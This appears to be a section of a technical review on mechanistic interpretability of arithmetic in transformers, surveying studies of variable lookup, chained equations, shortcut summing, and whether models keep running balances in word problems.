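The simplest case has only one calculation. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that assign numbers to variables and end with one addition. The numbers run from 0 to 58, and the addition is modulo 59, so 47 + 30 gives 77 − 59 = 18. Each operand can be a number or one of twelve variables.

The model has one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Its only MLP comes after the second attention layer, because the researchers found that the task didn't need one in the first layer. Every sequence has 16 tokens, with random padding among the assignments so that the model can't rely on fixed positions. The format leaves out the equals signs in the assignments and puts the plus sign before the operands. This invented example, with underscores for padding, asks for f + d:

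```
c 1 _ f 47 _ _ d 30 _ _ _ + f d =
```

In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the token 47 gets a copy of the name f, 30 gets a copy of d, and 1 gets a copy of c. In the same layer, the final equals sign attends to the two operands and gets copies of f and d.

In layer 2, an attention head uses the names copied to the equals sign to find the numbers. Suppose the copied names are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and the equals sign holds half of f plus half of d. Its dot product is 0.5 with the name stored at 47, 0.5 with the name at 30, and 0 with the name at 1. If the learned matrices multiply these products by 16, the scores are 8, 8 and 0. Ignoring the other tokens, 47 and 30 each get 49.99% of the attention, and 1 gets 0.02%. The head adds an equal mixture of 47 and 30 to the equals sign.

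These are two parallel lookbacks in which the names serve as pointers and addresses, and the numbers are the payloads. Exoo and colleagues call the mechanism a modified induction head. It finds a number by matching a name, as an induction head would, but passes the number to the MLP instead of outputting it as the answer.

The MLP then has to turn the mixture into 18. It does so with waves, a method known from earlier work on modular addition. The researchers' theoretical analysis uses a simplified MLP that represents a number n as a rotation by n times an angle θ, adds the two rotations and squares the result:

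(e^(47iθ) + e^(30iθ))² = e^(94iθ) + e^(60iθ) + 2e^(77iθ)

The angle θ is 2πk/59, and the MLP does this for every k from 1 to 59. Together, the terms give each possible answer a score. Modulo 59, 77 becomes 18, which scores 2, and 94 and 60 become 35 and 1, which score 1 each. All other answers score 0. The trained MLP also uses waves, and the researchers show that one of its neurons matches the predicted pattern almost perfectly.

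An equal mixture of 47 and 30 doesn't preserve their order. This doesn't matter for addition, but an MLP that received only the mixture couldn't distinguish 47 − 30 from 30 − 47.

### The same adder for numbers and variables

The mixture should be the same for a sequence that ends in 47 + 30 with no variables. Exoo and colleagues found that the vectors at the equals sign, just before the MLP, pointed in nearly the same direction whether the operands were numbers or variables.

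They also tested the adder without the rest of the model. They took the initial vectors for two numbers, applied the second layer's value and output matrices to each, and fed the sum to the MLP. This skips the text and the search for the operands. The answer was right for all but two of the 3,481 possible pairs (99.94%), which is strong evidence that the MLP does the addition and needs only the two numbers.

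The evidence for the search comes from attention patterns and the learned weights. In layer 2, the matching score for two variable names is highest when the names are the same. The researchers report no test that swapped only the names, but such a small model has few other routes for the numbers to reach the equals sign.

If the search and the addition are separate, the model should handle combinations it has never seen. The researchers removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form. If they held out 1 + 3, for instance, the model also never saw c + 3 in a sequence that assigned 1 to c. It still answered 99.4% of the held-out pairs correctly. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two operand positions during training. When tested on sequences with these variables in the unfamiliar position, the model answered 99.6% correctly.

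The model could add unseen pairs of numbers only after training on about a quarter of all possible pairs. For sums of two variables, it needed at least one training sequence with such a sum for every five sums without variables.

The model learned to add before it learned to look up variables:

| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | The MLP learns to add numbers given directly. |
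| 5,300 to 5,400 | The equals sign starts to attend to both operands, names start to match clearly, and accuracy on sums with variables jumps. |
| 14,500 to 16,000 | The model learns to find the value of b in an operand position that training left out. |

A second training run had the same two jumps at different times, with the late one involving the variable k instead of b.

A theorem in the study suggests why the model learns to add first. Once the MLP can add, attending to the right number improves the answer, so training can teach the model where to attend. In a simplified model where layer 1 and the MLP already work, a single training step on sums with one variable is enough to direct attention to matching names. This resembles the easy-to-hard training described earlier, with direct sums as the easy examples.

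Every variable in these sequences is assigned a number directly, so none of them contains a variable-to-variable link. The model also couldn't use a sum in a further calculation, because its only MLP comes at the end. The study therefore explains how retrieval supplies the numbers for an addition, but not how the sum becomes available for the next retrieval.

### Using a result in the next equation

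Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, studied a looped transformer, like Ouro, on programs in which equations depend on the results of earlier ones. The equations use addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23. The model has to give the value of every variable, and an answer counts as correct only if all the values are right.

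One program from the study includes these equations, written here in ordinary notation:

```
x7 = 20
x42 = 2
x88 = 6
x23 = x7 + x42
x91 = x42 + x88
x101 = x23 × x91
```

In the first pass, the model fills in the three given numbers. In the second, it computes 22 for x23 and 8 for x91. In the third, it multiplies these to get 176, which is 15 modulo 23.

For each equation, one layer fetches the names of the variables it depends on, and the next layer uses those names to fetch the values. The feedforward network (MLP) then does the arithmetic. After each pass, the model converts its internal state into discrete symbols and back into vectors. Each variable has an initially empty slot for its value. Once the slot for x23 contains 22, the equation for x101 can fetch that number as if the program had stated it.

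The model does the arithmetic at the link, and the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of levels in the program. After training on programs with up to 32 variables, the full version was almost perfect on programs with 128. A standard transformer trained to write out its steps worked only up to about 40. Models trained only on the final values failed on all but small programs, even when looped.

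Training guided the full version towards this procedure. In every pass, it penalised errors in the values that the model should have been able to compute by then. The researchers also inserted wrong values during training to teach the model to correct mistakes. Their results show that a transformer can repeat retrieval and arithmetic reliably, but models trained on ordinary text don't get this guidance.

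### When intermediate values become readable

To find out when pretrained models compute intermediate values, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. All numbers and results are single digits. The prompt includes three solved examples that write out the steps, and these steps repeat each equation before solving it. For the problem above, a model would write:

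```
A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6
```

The researchers trained linear probes to read each variable's value at every token and layer. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and called a value available once accuracy exceeded 90%. The table gives the best accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before it started writing:

| Problem | Value | Calculations needed | Best accuracy before writing |
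|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 1 | 35.8% |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A | A | 1 | 49.2% |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A | B | 2 | 21.6% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A | 2 | 17.9% |

All of these values became readable during writing. The other models gave similar results on the last problem. Before writing, the best probe accuracy was between 29% and 67% for B and between 18% and 26% for A. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% for A, which is probably what a probe gets by always choosing the most common digit.

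*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported instead that models had already solved subproblems needing a single calculation before they began writing. In the later version, no calculation such as 2 + 3 appears in both the training and the test problems for the probes. Single-digit numbers and results allow only 110 different additions and subtractions, so without this separation a probe could learn that a vector containing 2, plus and 3 goes with 5, even if the model never did the addition. The later figures are therefore a better guide to what the model has computed.

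Interchange interventions in Qwen2.5-7B also suggest that the model does most of the computation while writing its answer. Replacing the states at B = 2 + 3 in the problem had almost no effect on the 5 the model later wrote for B, but replacing them at the model's written copy of that equation did affect it. When the model then wrote A = 1 + 5, it took the 5 from the written result and didn't calculate it again.

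### Answering without written steps

Writing out steps lets a model postpone a calculation. Kudo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on answering problems like A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 immediately, a setup closer to the chains in earlier sections. It got 77.8% of the problems right. Before it began its answer, the probes could read B in 69.1% of cases and A in 40.8%, both clearly more than when it wrote out every step. During the answer, the figures rose to 79.2% and 80.7%.

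The results were similar when the model wrote only B = 5, A = 6, without repeating the equations. Before the model began writing, the probes recovered B's value in 69.7% of cases and A's in 34.8%. In both formats, the model has to give a result without first rewriting the equation. The solved examples show this before the problem starts, so the model may compute more while reading because it will need the result sooner. This explanation is untested, and the researchers didn't report a test of whether the model uses B to find A when it answers immediately.

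The study also includes problems with an irrelevant third equation, such as C = 4 + 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes recovered C in at most 43.7% of cases. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids calculating values it doesn't need. But before the model began writing, the probes recovered B, which it does need, in only 47.7% of cases. The clear difference appears while the model is writing, when the figure for B reaches 100%, so the model may treat both equations similarly while reading.

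### A chain of equations in order

Longer chains make it easier to see whether a result passes from one equation to the next. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch to solve such chains without writing out the steps. Each problem has one to five equations modulo 23. The first equation adds or subtracts two numbers, and each later one combines the previous variable with a new number.

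In one training set, the equations always appeared in the order needed to solve them. The model trained on it correctly answered all new problems with up to five equations. It also got 99% right with six equations and nearly 90% with seven, although its training data contained no chains that long.

The researchers first changed one number and traced its effect. The effect moved down the program from the end of one equation to the end of the next, in later and later layers, much like a copied value in a plain chain. The model could be passing on a result or the original operands, so they then changed several numbers at once:

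| Version | First two equations | Value of d |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 | 15 |
| Same result | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 | 15 |
| Different result | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4 | 9 |

The next equation is c = 1 + d in each version. The effect continued through the later equations when the value of the second variable changed, but faded between the second and third equations when that value stayed the same. If the operands had stayed on their own lines until the question, replacing the state of just one of those lines should still have changed the answer in late layers.

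Lin and colleagues conclude that the model computes each result at the end of its equation, but their test doesn't rule out that it stores the numbers there and adds them later. If the state at the second equation contained 4, 6 and 5 separately, replacing it with one that contained 4, 1 and 10 would also leave the total unchanged. The small model trained on arithmetic modulo 59 holds two unadded numbers at the equals sign in this way before its MLP adds them. Lin and colleagues also found that attention mattered most in the middle layers, while the MLPs mattered mainly in the early and final ones, so it isn't clear where the additions happen. Probes for intermediate values, trained and tested on different sums, could help settle this.

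Another experiment limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes six tokens. When each token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the model could no longer solve five-equation problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could attend to the end of the previous equation. This fits a procedure that passes something from one equation to the next. The variable the model needs always comes from the previous equation, so it can read from there without matching names.

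### Shuffled equations and subtracted variables

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in the training data, the model did much worse. On test problems that were also shuffled, it still solved all those with two equations, but only 83% with three, 53% with four and 37% with five. Putting the test equations back in order raised accuracy on five-equation problems only to 43%.

Most errors occurred when an equation subtracted a variable from a number, as in b = 3 − a. The table gives the accuracy on problems in random order:

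| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 equations | 4 equations | 5 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 9% |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | – | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | – | – | 2% |

Guessing would give about 4%. With five equations, the model is thus close to guessing as soon as two of them subtract a variable.

The researchers propose that the model adds up the visible numbers with the signs in front of them. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is the correct value of c, and the order of the equations doesn't matter. If the middle equation is b = 3 − a instead, the correct value of b is −5, or 18 modulo 23, and c is 22, but adding the visible numbers gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15.

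To get 22 from the same numbers, the model would have to change the signs of 6 and 2 but not 4, because 6 and 2 are both part of a. This requires identifying which numbers come before the subtraction in the chain. In a shuffled program, only the references provide that information.

The shortcut probably explains only part of the model's behavior. A model that only added the visible numbers would get almost every problem with one subtracted variable wrong, but this one solved 73% of such problems when they had three equations. It may have learned some of the necessary sign changes for short chains. By contrast, the model trained on ordered equations did only slightly worse when more equations subtracted a variable, even in problems with seven equations.

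Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in four large models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They asked each model for a direct answer to three-equation problems, with 100 problems for each number of subtracted variables. They kept intermediate results between 0 and 22 so the models didn't need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. The order of the equations affected accuracy much less.

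GPT-4o also did better on nine equations with no subtracted variables than on three equations with two subtracted variables. If it worked through each link in turn, the chain of nine should be much harder. The result makes more sense if the model can often skip the links and add the numbers. However, these tests measured only the answers. The models may be worse at computing 3 − a than a − 3 even in a single equation, which would lower the scores even if they used no shortcut.

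High scores on sums are therefore weak evidence of how many links a model can follow. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct correctly answered more than half of the five-step addition and subtraction problems without written steps, while models with about 7 billion parameters rarely solved multi-step problems. The larger model could have solved some of the five-step problems by adding the visible numbers, if the problems allow it.

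### When adding the visible numbers is enough

Adding the visible numbers with their signs gives the right answer when all of them belong to the queried chain and each link only adds or subtracts a number. This shortcut fails if a link subtracts a variable or multiplies. In a = 5, b = a + 3, c = b × 4, the model has to add before it multiplies, so it needs the intermediate value b = 8 or some equivalent way to track the order.

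A simple sum also fails when there is a distractor chain, but a model still doesn't have to compute intermediate values. It could use a relay like the one in Qwen3-8B to select the right lines, then add their numbers at the question. This would explain correct answers with distractors even if no line contained an intermediate result.

The best evidence for computing along the chain comes from models whose training made this method easy to learn. Altabaa and colleagues' model received a training signal for every intermediate value, and Lin and colleagues' successful model could always find the result it needed in the equation just before. When the equations were shuffled and training rewarded only the answer, the model relied largely on the visible numbers. Pretrained models also see calculations in many orders, and the results for subtracted variables suggest that they often use a similar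 shortcut when they can't write out the steps. Qwen2.5-7B's results on two-step problems are more mixed, because probes could often decode the intermediate value before the model answered.

A test on pretrained models could combine two chains of equal length with equations that subtract or multiply variables. Researchers could first find the directions that encode the number on a plain line such as b = 8, then swap only those directions on the line b = a + 3. If the model stores a calculated result in the same form as a given number, the swap should change the value it uses for b in the next equation. If the line holds only the operands, the swap shouldn't change that value.

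## Do models update quantities in stories about transfers and purchases by looking back?

Stories in which people give and buy things combine references to another person's amount with amounts that change and have to be added up. This one is short enough to work through by hand:

Ann has 8 apples. Bob has as many as Ann. Ann gives Bob 3 apples. Bob buys 2 apples. How many apples does Bob have?

The answer is 13. As a program, the story needs five assignments for its four statements, because the gift changes two amounts:

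```
ann = 8
bob = ann
ann = ann - 3
bob = bob + 3
bob = bob + 2
bob?
```

"Bob has as many as Ann" compares the two at that point in the story, so Bob starts with 8. If a model stored only a reference to Ann and followed it after the gift, it would find that Ann has 5 and answer 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. This is the same mistake as giving b the new value of a when a program reassigns a after b = a.

An answer of 10 doesn't prove that a model made this mistake, though. A model that ignores the gift also gets 8 + 2 = 10, and changing the numbers doesn't help, because following the reference late takes the gift away from Bob's starting amount before adding it back. The correct answer isn't strong evidence either, since adding all the numbers in the story gives 13. Inserting "Ann eats 1 apple" right after the gift separates these cases:

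| What the model does | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Ann's amount at the time of the comparison | 8 + 3 + 2 | 13 |
| Follows the reference to Ann only at the end | (8 − 3 − 1) + 3 + 2 | 9 |
| Ignores the gift | 8 + 2 | 10 |
| Counts the gift as a loss for Bob | 8 − 3 + 2 | 7 |
| Combines all the numbers, subtracting only what Ann ate | 8 + 3 − 1 + 2 | 12 |

### One event, two balances

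A *transfer* is a single event that moves an amount from a sender to a receiver. Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2024), in *MathGAP*, use it as one of the building blocks for generating arithmetic word problems. In simplified notation, the gift is

transfer(sender: Ann, receiver: Bob, amount: 3)

and its effects are

receiver's new amount = receiver's old amount + 3

sender's new amount = sender's old amount − 3

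Opedal and colleagues illustrate an inference rule that updates the receiver's quantity, and they note that the rule depends on the order of events. If we move "Bob has as many as Ann" to after the gift in the Ann and Bob story, both have 5 apples at that point, and Bob ends up with 7. The sentences and numbers are the same, so a model that only adds the numbers would still answer 13.

A purchase is simpler than a transfer because, if we ignore the money, it changes only one amount. When Ann gives Bob 3 items, the 3 must be added if the question is about Bob and subtracted if it is about Ann. The model processes this sentence before it reaches the question, when either operation could still be needed.

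### A running balance or a late sum

If the model computes at the link, as in the programs with calculations, it keeps a *running balance* and updates both amounts as it reads:

| After this sentence | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has 8 apples. | 8 | – |
| Bob has as many as Ann. | 8 | 8 |
| Ann gives Bob 3 apples. | 5 | 11 |
| Bob buys 2 apples. | 5 | 13 |

The names in "Ann gives Bob 3 apples" come before the number, so their tokens can't hold the new balances. The model would have to store both Ann's 5 and Bob's 11 at the "3" token or a later one, such as the full stop. It would also have to compute Bob's 11 in an earlier layer than his 13.

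Alternatively, the model could compute a *late sum*, leaving each number where it is and storing beside it who gained or lost that amount. At the question, attention would use Bob as a pointer, fetch 8, 3 and 2, and pass them to an MLP to add. The 3 and the 2 are each one lookback away, but the 8 takes an extra link because the sentence that gives Bob's starting amount refers to Ann instead of containing a number. If the pointer led to Ann's amount after the gift instead of her original 8, the model would wrongly answer 10.

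The model could also combine the two methods by copying the 8 to Bob while reading and collecting his later changes at the question.

### The operation arrives before the numbers

Some of the closest evidence comes from stories with one person and one change. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated 3,600 problems from 1,200 templates. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written steps a model may produce before its answer. In a typical pair of problems, someone has 5 apples and gets 3 more in one problem but gives 3 away in the other.

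The researchers examined the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-8B, a model with 32 layers. They applied the model's output matrix to that token's vector after each layer to see which words scored highest. Words for the operation, such as "plus", appeared around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs began to produce the result around layer 18.

They then took the state at the last token of a story that requires 5 + 3 and inserted it into a story that requires 11 − 7, one layer at a time:

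| Layer of the inserted state | What it brings from the first story | Answer it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | addition | 18, from 11 + 7 |
| 15 and 16 | addition and the numbers 5 and 3 | 8 |
| 18 | the calculation or its result | 8 |

Neither story has the answer 18, so the model must have applied the inserted operation to the numbers in the story it was reading. This is evidence against a running balance being the only source of the answer. If the model had already computed 11 − 7 while reading, and the last token could retrieve only the resulting 4, inserting an addition could not produce 18. The model might still store the 4 somewhere without using it here.

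The operation also transfers from a story that contains no numbers. The researchers took a state from a story about x and y whose answer is x − y, and inserted it into a story that requires 5 + 3. The answer changed from 8 to 2, even when the two stories had different wording. Cheng and colleagues found the same order of steps in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The operation first appeared around layer 18 in the 7B model and layer 29 in the 14B model, and the calculation started around layers 22 and 36, respectively.

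These stories are easier than the one about Ann and Bob because the verb alone determines whether the amount in question goes up or down. "Gives away", for example, always means subtraction. For Ann and Bob, the model has to combine the verb with the person in the question before it can choose a sign. One of the printed examples has its labels reversed, so saving photos counts as adding free storage space. A few such mistakes in the data would weaken the measured effects but are unlikely to create them.

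The researchers also studied problems with two operations, where a running balance would include an intermediate total that the text doesn't state. Llama-3-8B solved only 16.5% of these, so they analysed only the two Qwen models. Because the analysis covered only the last token, it can't show whether an earlier token held the intermediate total.

### A late sum that works for equations but not for stories

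Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether a model needs to do any arithmetic before the last token. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as 42 + 20 + 15 = and restricted how it could process them:

1. In place of the first fifteen layers, they gave each token its average state over prompts with the same operation and the same token in that place, but with other numbers varied. The token 20 still held 20, but no information about 42 or 15.
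2. In the next two layers, only the last token could read from the others.
3. In the remaining layers, each token could read only from itself and the marker at the start of the text.

The last token therefore had two layers to collect the numbers, and then had to finish the calculation alone. Of the problems that the full model solved, the restricted model solved 99.5% for A + B + C and 94.4% for A + B − C. It couldn't have used a running total at the second number, because that token never received the first number.

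The two layers also matter in the unrestricted model. Blocking the last token from reading the other tokens in just the first of these layers sharply lowered accuracy on every type of calculation. In the A + B + C task, three of the important heads each attended to a different number. The researchers could remove 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers and keep 95.5% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that a late sum is enough for bare equations. But when the researchers applied the same restrictions to other kinds of text, stories and code failed almost completely:

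| Prompt | Accuracy of the full model | Share of those answers the restricted model also gets right |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of A and B is | 100% | 100% |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| John has A cookies, Jane has B, and the question is how many they have together | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| John has A cookies and gives Jane B, and the question is how many John has | 99.4% | 2.0% |
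| Python code that assigns A to a and B to b, then prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The same code, but printing a − b | 100% | 2.0% |

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that interpreting stories and code requires additional components. The failure doesn't show that the model keeps a running balance, since each of these problems needs only one calculation.

A possible explanation is that the numbers move to other tokens before the last token reads them. In `print(a + b)`, for example, the second `a` could fetch its number from the assignment. In the cookie story, the number could move to the word "cookies" or to the full stop. The averaging would erase such copies because it mixes prompts with different numbers. The last token might still add the numbers late, but would collect them from different places. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the numbers in their stories reached the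 last token in about the same layers as in the bare equations.

The study doesn't test this explanation. One could test it by restoring the original states at the second "a", or at the words after each number, and seeing whether the restricted model recovers. If it did, the missing component would be retrieval rather than arithmetic at an earlier token.

### Looking for the first total before the second event

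A more direct test of a running balance requires stories with two changes. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) uses such stories to study Ouro-1.4B, the looped model from the experiments on longer chains. In one example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more from a friend and uses 13 on a card. The answer is 47, and the total after the gift, 60, never appears in the text.

This total is hard to find with an ordinary probe because traces of the given numbers can reach the token being tested. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed in only one digit, and subtracted their average state from each copy's state to remove what they had in common. A probe at the last token of the prompt could then identify the digit in 92% to 97% of cases, compared with only 15% to 23% without the subtraction. Even the number of benches in an irrelevant sentence left a readable trace.

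An ordinary probe can therefore miss a number that is present. A probe can also make the opposite error by working out the total itself, so Merin counted only the accuracy above what a probe could achieve from separate copies of the inputs. Another set of stories came in two versions, in which the friend either gave the main character stickers or took some away. If the model computes the first total, a + b should stand out when the friend gives stickers and a − b when the friend takes them.

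The sum and the difference did follow the story, but only once the model was already giving its answer. The researcher supplied the first digit of the correct answer and tested the state just before the second. The figures show how far the probe exceeded the accuracy possible from separate copies, in percentage points:

| Story | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| The friend gave stickers | 20.7 | 8.2 |
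| The friend took stickers | 7.8 | 26.7 |

A stricter test, based on how much of the variation in the states each total explains, gave the same result. But the effect was small, at under 1% of the variation left after accounting for the inputs and the answer. It could also arise without the model calculating a + b as a separate step, because adding c back to the answer, a + b − c, gives the same total.

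It isn't clear whether the model uses this information either. When Merin replaced the part of the state that encoded a + b with the corresponding part from another problem, the next digit changed to match in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random part of the same size. Replacing the part that encoded the answer changed the digit in 91% of pairs.

The result for the earlier sentence, about the gift, is more direct evidence on whether the model keeps a running balance. At the end of that sentence, before the model had read the second change, the stricter test found no clear total. Merin estimates that the test would probably have detected a signal as strong as the one found later. Replacing the whole state at that position also left the answer unchanged. The model therefore doesn't seem to use a balance stored there, although it could keep one at another token.

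Another experiment, with short equations in Qwen2.5-7B, supports the same conclusion. The model had to solve equations such as a = k + b, where b was itself a sum, without writing any steps. Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between the equation for b and the position just before the answer with those from a paired problem. If those tokens carried the value of b, the answer should have changed to match. It did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the numbers in the equation for b. In pairs whose answers differed, replacing the states at the five tokens transferred the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. These tokens may therefore carry something close to the answer, but the model gets most of the information from the original numbers.

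These results suggest that the model computes the total late rather than keeping a running balance. The main evidence is that replacing the state after the first event had no effect. The evidence is limited, because Merin's study is a single-author preprint that tests only one small looped model on the stories. The friend in the stories also has no amount of their own, so the model never needs to update two balances.

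### What carries over from boxes

The experiments on boxes suggest how a model could collect Bob's gains. The 3 from the gift and the 2 from the purchase could both become available under Bob's name, like objects put into the same box. The model would then add the numbers instead of listing them.

A tag that suppresses a removed object can't turn 8 into 5, because suppressing either the 8 or the 3 would only leave the other number. To find how many Ann has left after the gift, the model has to fetch both numbers and subtract 3 from 8.

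The tag on the 3 would therefore have to mean "subtract" instead of "leave out". It would also have to depend on the person, whereas the tag in the box study was largely independent of the box. If the verb "gives" marked the 3 as a loss for both people, the model would correctly find that Ann has 5 apples but would wrongly answer 7 for Bob. Comparing questions about the sender and the receiver of the same gift could reveal this error.

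Numbers also repeat more easily than objects. If Bob receives 3 apples and then buys 3 more, both 3s count toward his total, even though the tokens are the same. A pointer that identifies only the number 3 wouldn't distinguish the two events. The model would need their order, the verbs or some other information to count both.

### What written steps change

Written steps let a model store an intermediate amount as an ordinary token:

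```
Bob starts with 8.
8 + 3 = 11
11 + 2 = 13
```

After writing 11, the model no longer needs to trace how Bob got it. For the next calculation, it can fetch the 11 in one link and get the 2 from the story. The model keeps a running balance in the text, whether or not it could keep one internally.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested how far written values behave like variables. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiplying long numbers and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed the words from the written steps and kept only the numbers and symbols, so the stored values mattered more than the explanation around them.

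They also changed individual values while the model was working. As the model multiplied 8493 × 7, they replaced a carried 2 with a 4. The model used the altered digit in its next steps and wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451. This shows that the written digit affected the calculation and wasn't just a record of a result the model had already found.

The model didn't always use the written value. When it had to multiply a number by 1, it often copied the number and ignored a change in the steps. Zhu and colleagues found that such shortcuts were the most common reason interventions failed in multiplication. Likewise, a written balance may not affect the answer, for example if the model can add the original numbers directly.

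Merin tested Qwen2.5-7B on short equations. When the model wrote the value of b and then used it to find a, replacing the part of its state that encoded b at the written digit changed a to match the new value in 81% of pairs. It is therefore much easier to show that a model fetches a written result than that it uses an unwritten one.

Written steps mainly help with calculation. Cheng and colleagues compared four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on *GSM8K*, a set of school-level word problems. On average, written steps raised accuracy by 58.7 percentage points when the models only had to calculate a given expression, but by just 6.7 points when they had to write an expression for a story that used letters instead of numbers. This comparison probably understates how much written steps help a model interpret a story, because an expression such as x + y − z is several tokens long, so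 a model can work it out one part at a time even without written steps.

Steps can also preserve a mistake. If the model writes "Bob starts with 5" because it used Ann's balance after the gift, it will reach the wrong answer, 10, even if every later calculation is correct. In a longer story, the steps leave several balances for Bob in the text, and the model has to pick the latest one. It may then make the same stale binding errors as it does with a variable that has many earlier values.

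### A proposed test for the two procedures

Interchange interventions could show whether a model keeps a running balance for Ann and Bob or adds the numbers late. The experiment requires a model that reliably answers such stories without writing out steps. The original story, whose answer is 13, stays the same, and each altered story changes one detail of it.

The swap is best done at the layer just before the final token starts to collect information from the story. If the model keeps a running balance, Bob's 13 should already be stored at the end of the purchase sentence by then, and changing the earlier number tokens should no longer affect the answer. If it computes a late sum, those tokens should still determine the answer.

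The following table is a proposal, not a set of findings. It assumes that the full stop after "Bob buys 2 apples" holds the latest balance and that the 3 carries information about who received it:

| Change in the altered story | Where its state goes into the original run | Answer with a running balance | Answer with a late sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start amount: Ann has 6 instead of 8 | the 8 | 13 | 11 |
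| Start amount: Ann has 6 instead of 8 | the full stop after the purchase | 11 | 13 |
| Transfer amount: Ann gives Bob 4 instead of 3 | the 3 | 13 | 14 |
| Transfer amount: Ann gives Bob 4 instead of 3 | the full stop after the purchase | 14 | 13 |
| Recipient: Ann gives the 3 apples to Cara | the 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Recipient: Ann gives the 3 apples to Cara | the full stop after the purchase | 10 | 13 |

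If a model copies the 8 to Bob early but retrieves the changes to his amount late, the results would be mixed. Replacing the state at the 8 would leave the answer at 13, but replacing the state at the 3 would still change it to 14. The copied 8 should then be stored somewhere in the sentence "Bob has as many as Ann", and inserting the state from the story with 6 apples there would change the answer to 11.

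The model could also store 8, 3 and 2 at the full stop without adding them, which would give the same answers as a running balance. To check this, researchers could swap only the directions that encode a single number, as in the test proposed for b = a + 3. A change in the answer would be good evidence that the model had stored a finished balance at the full stop.
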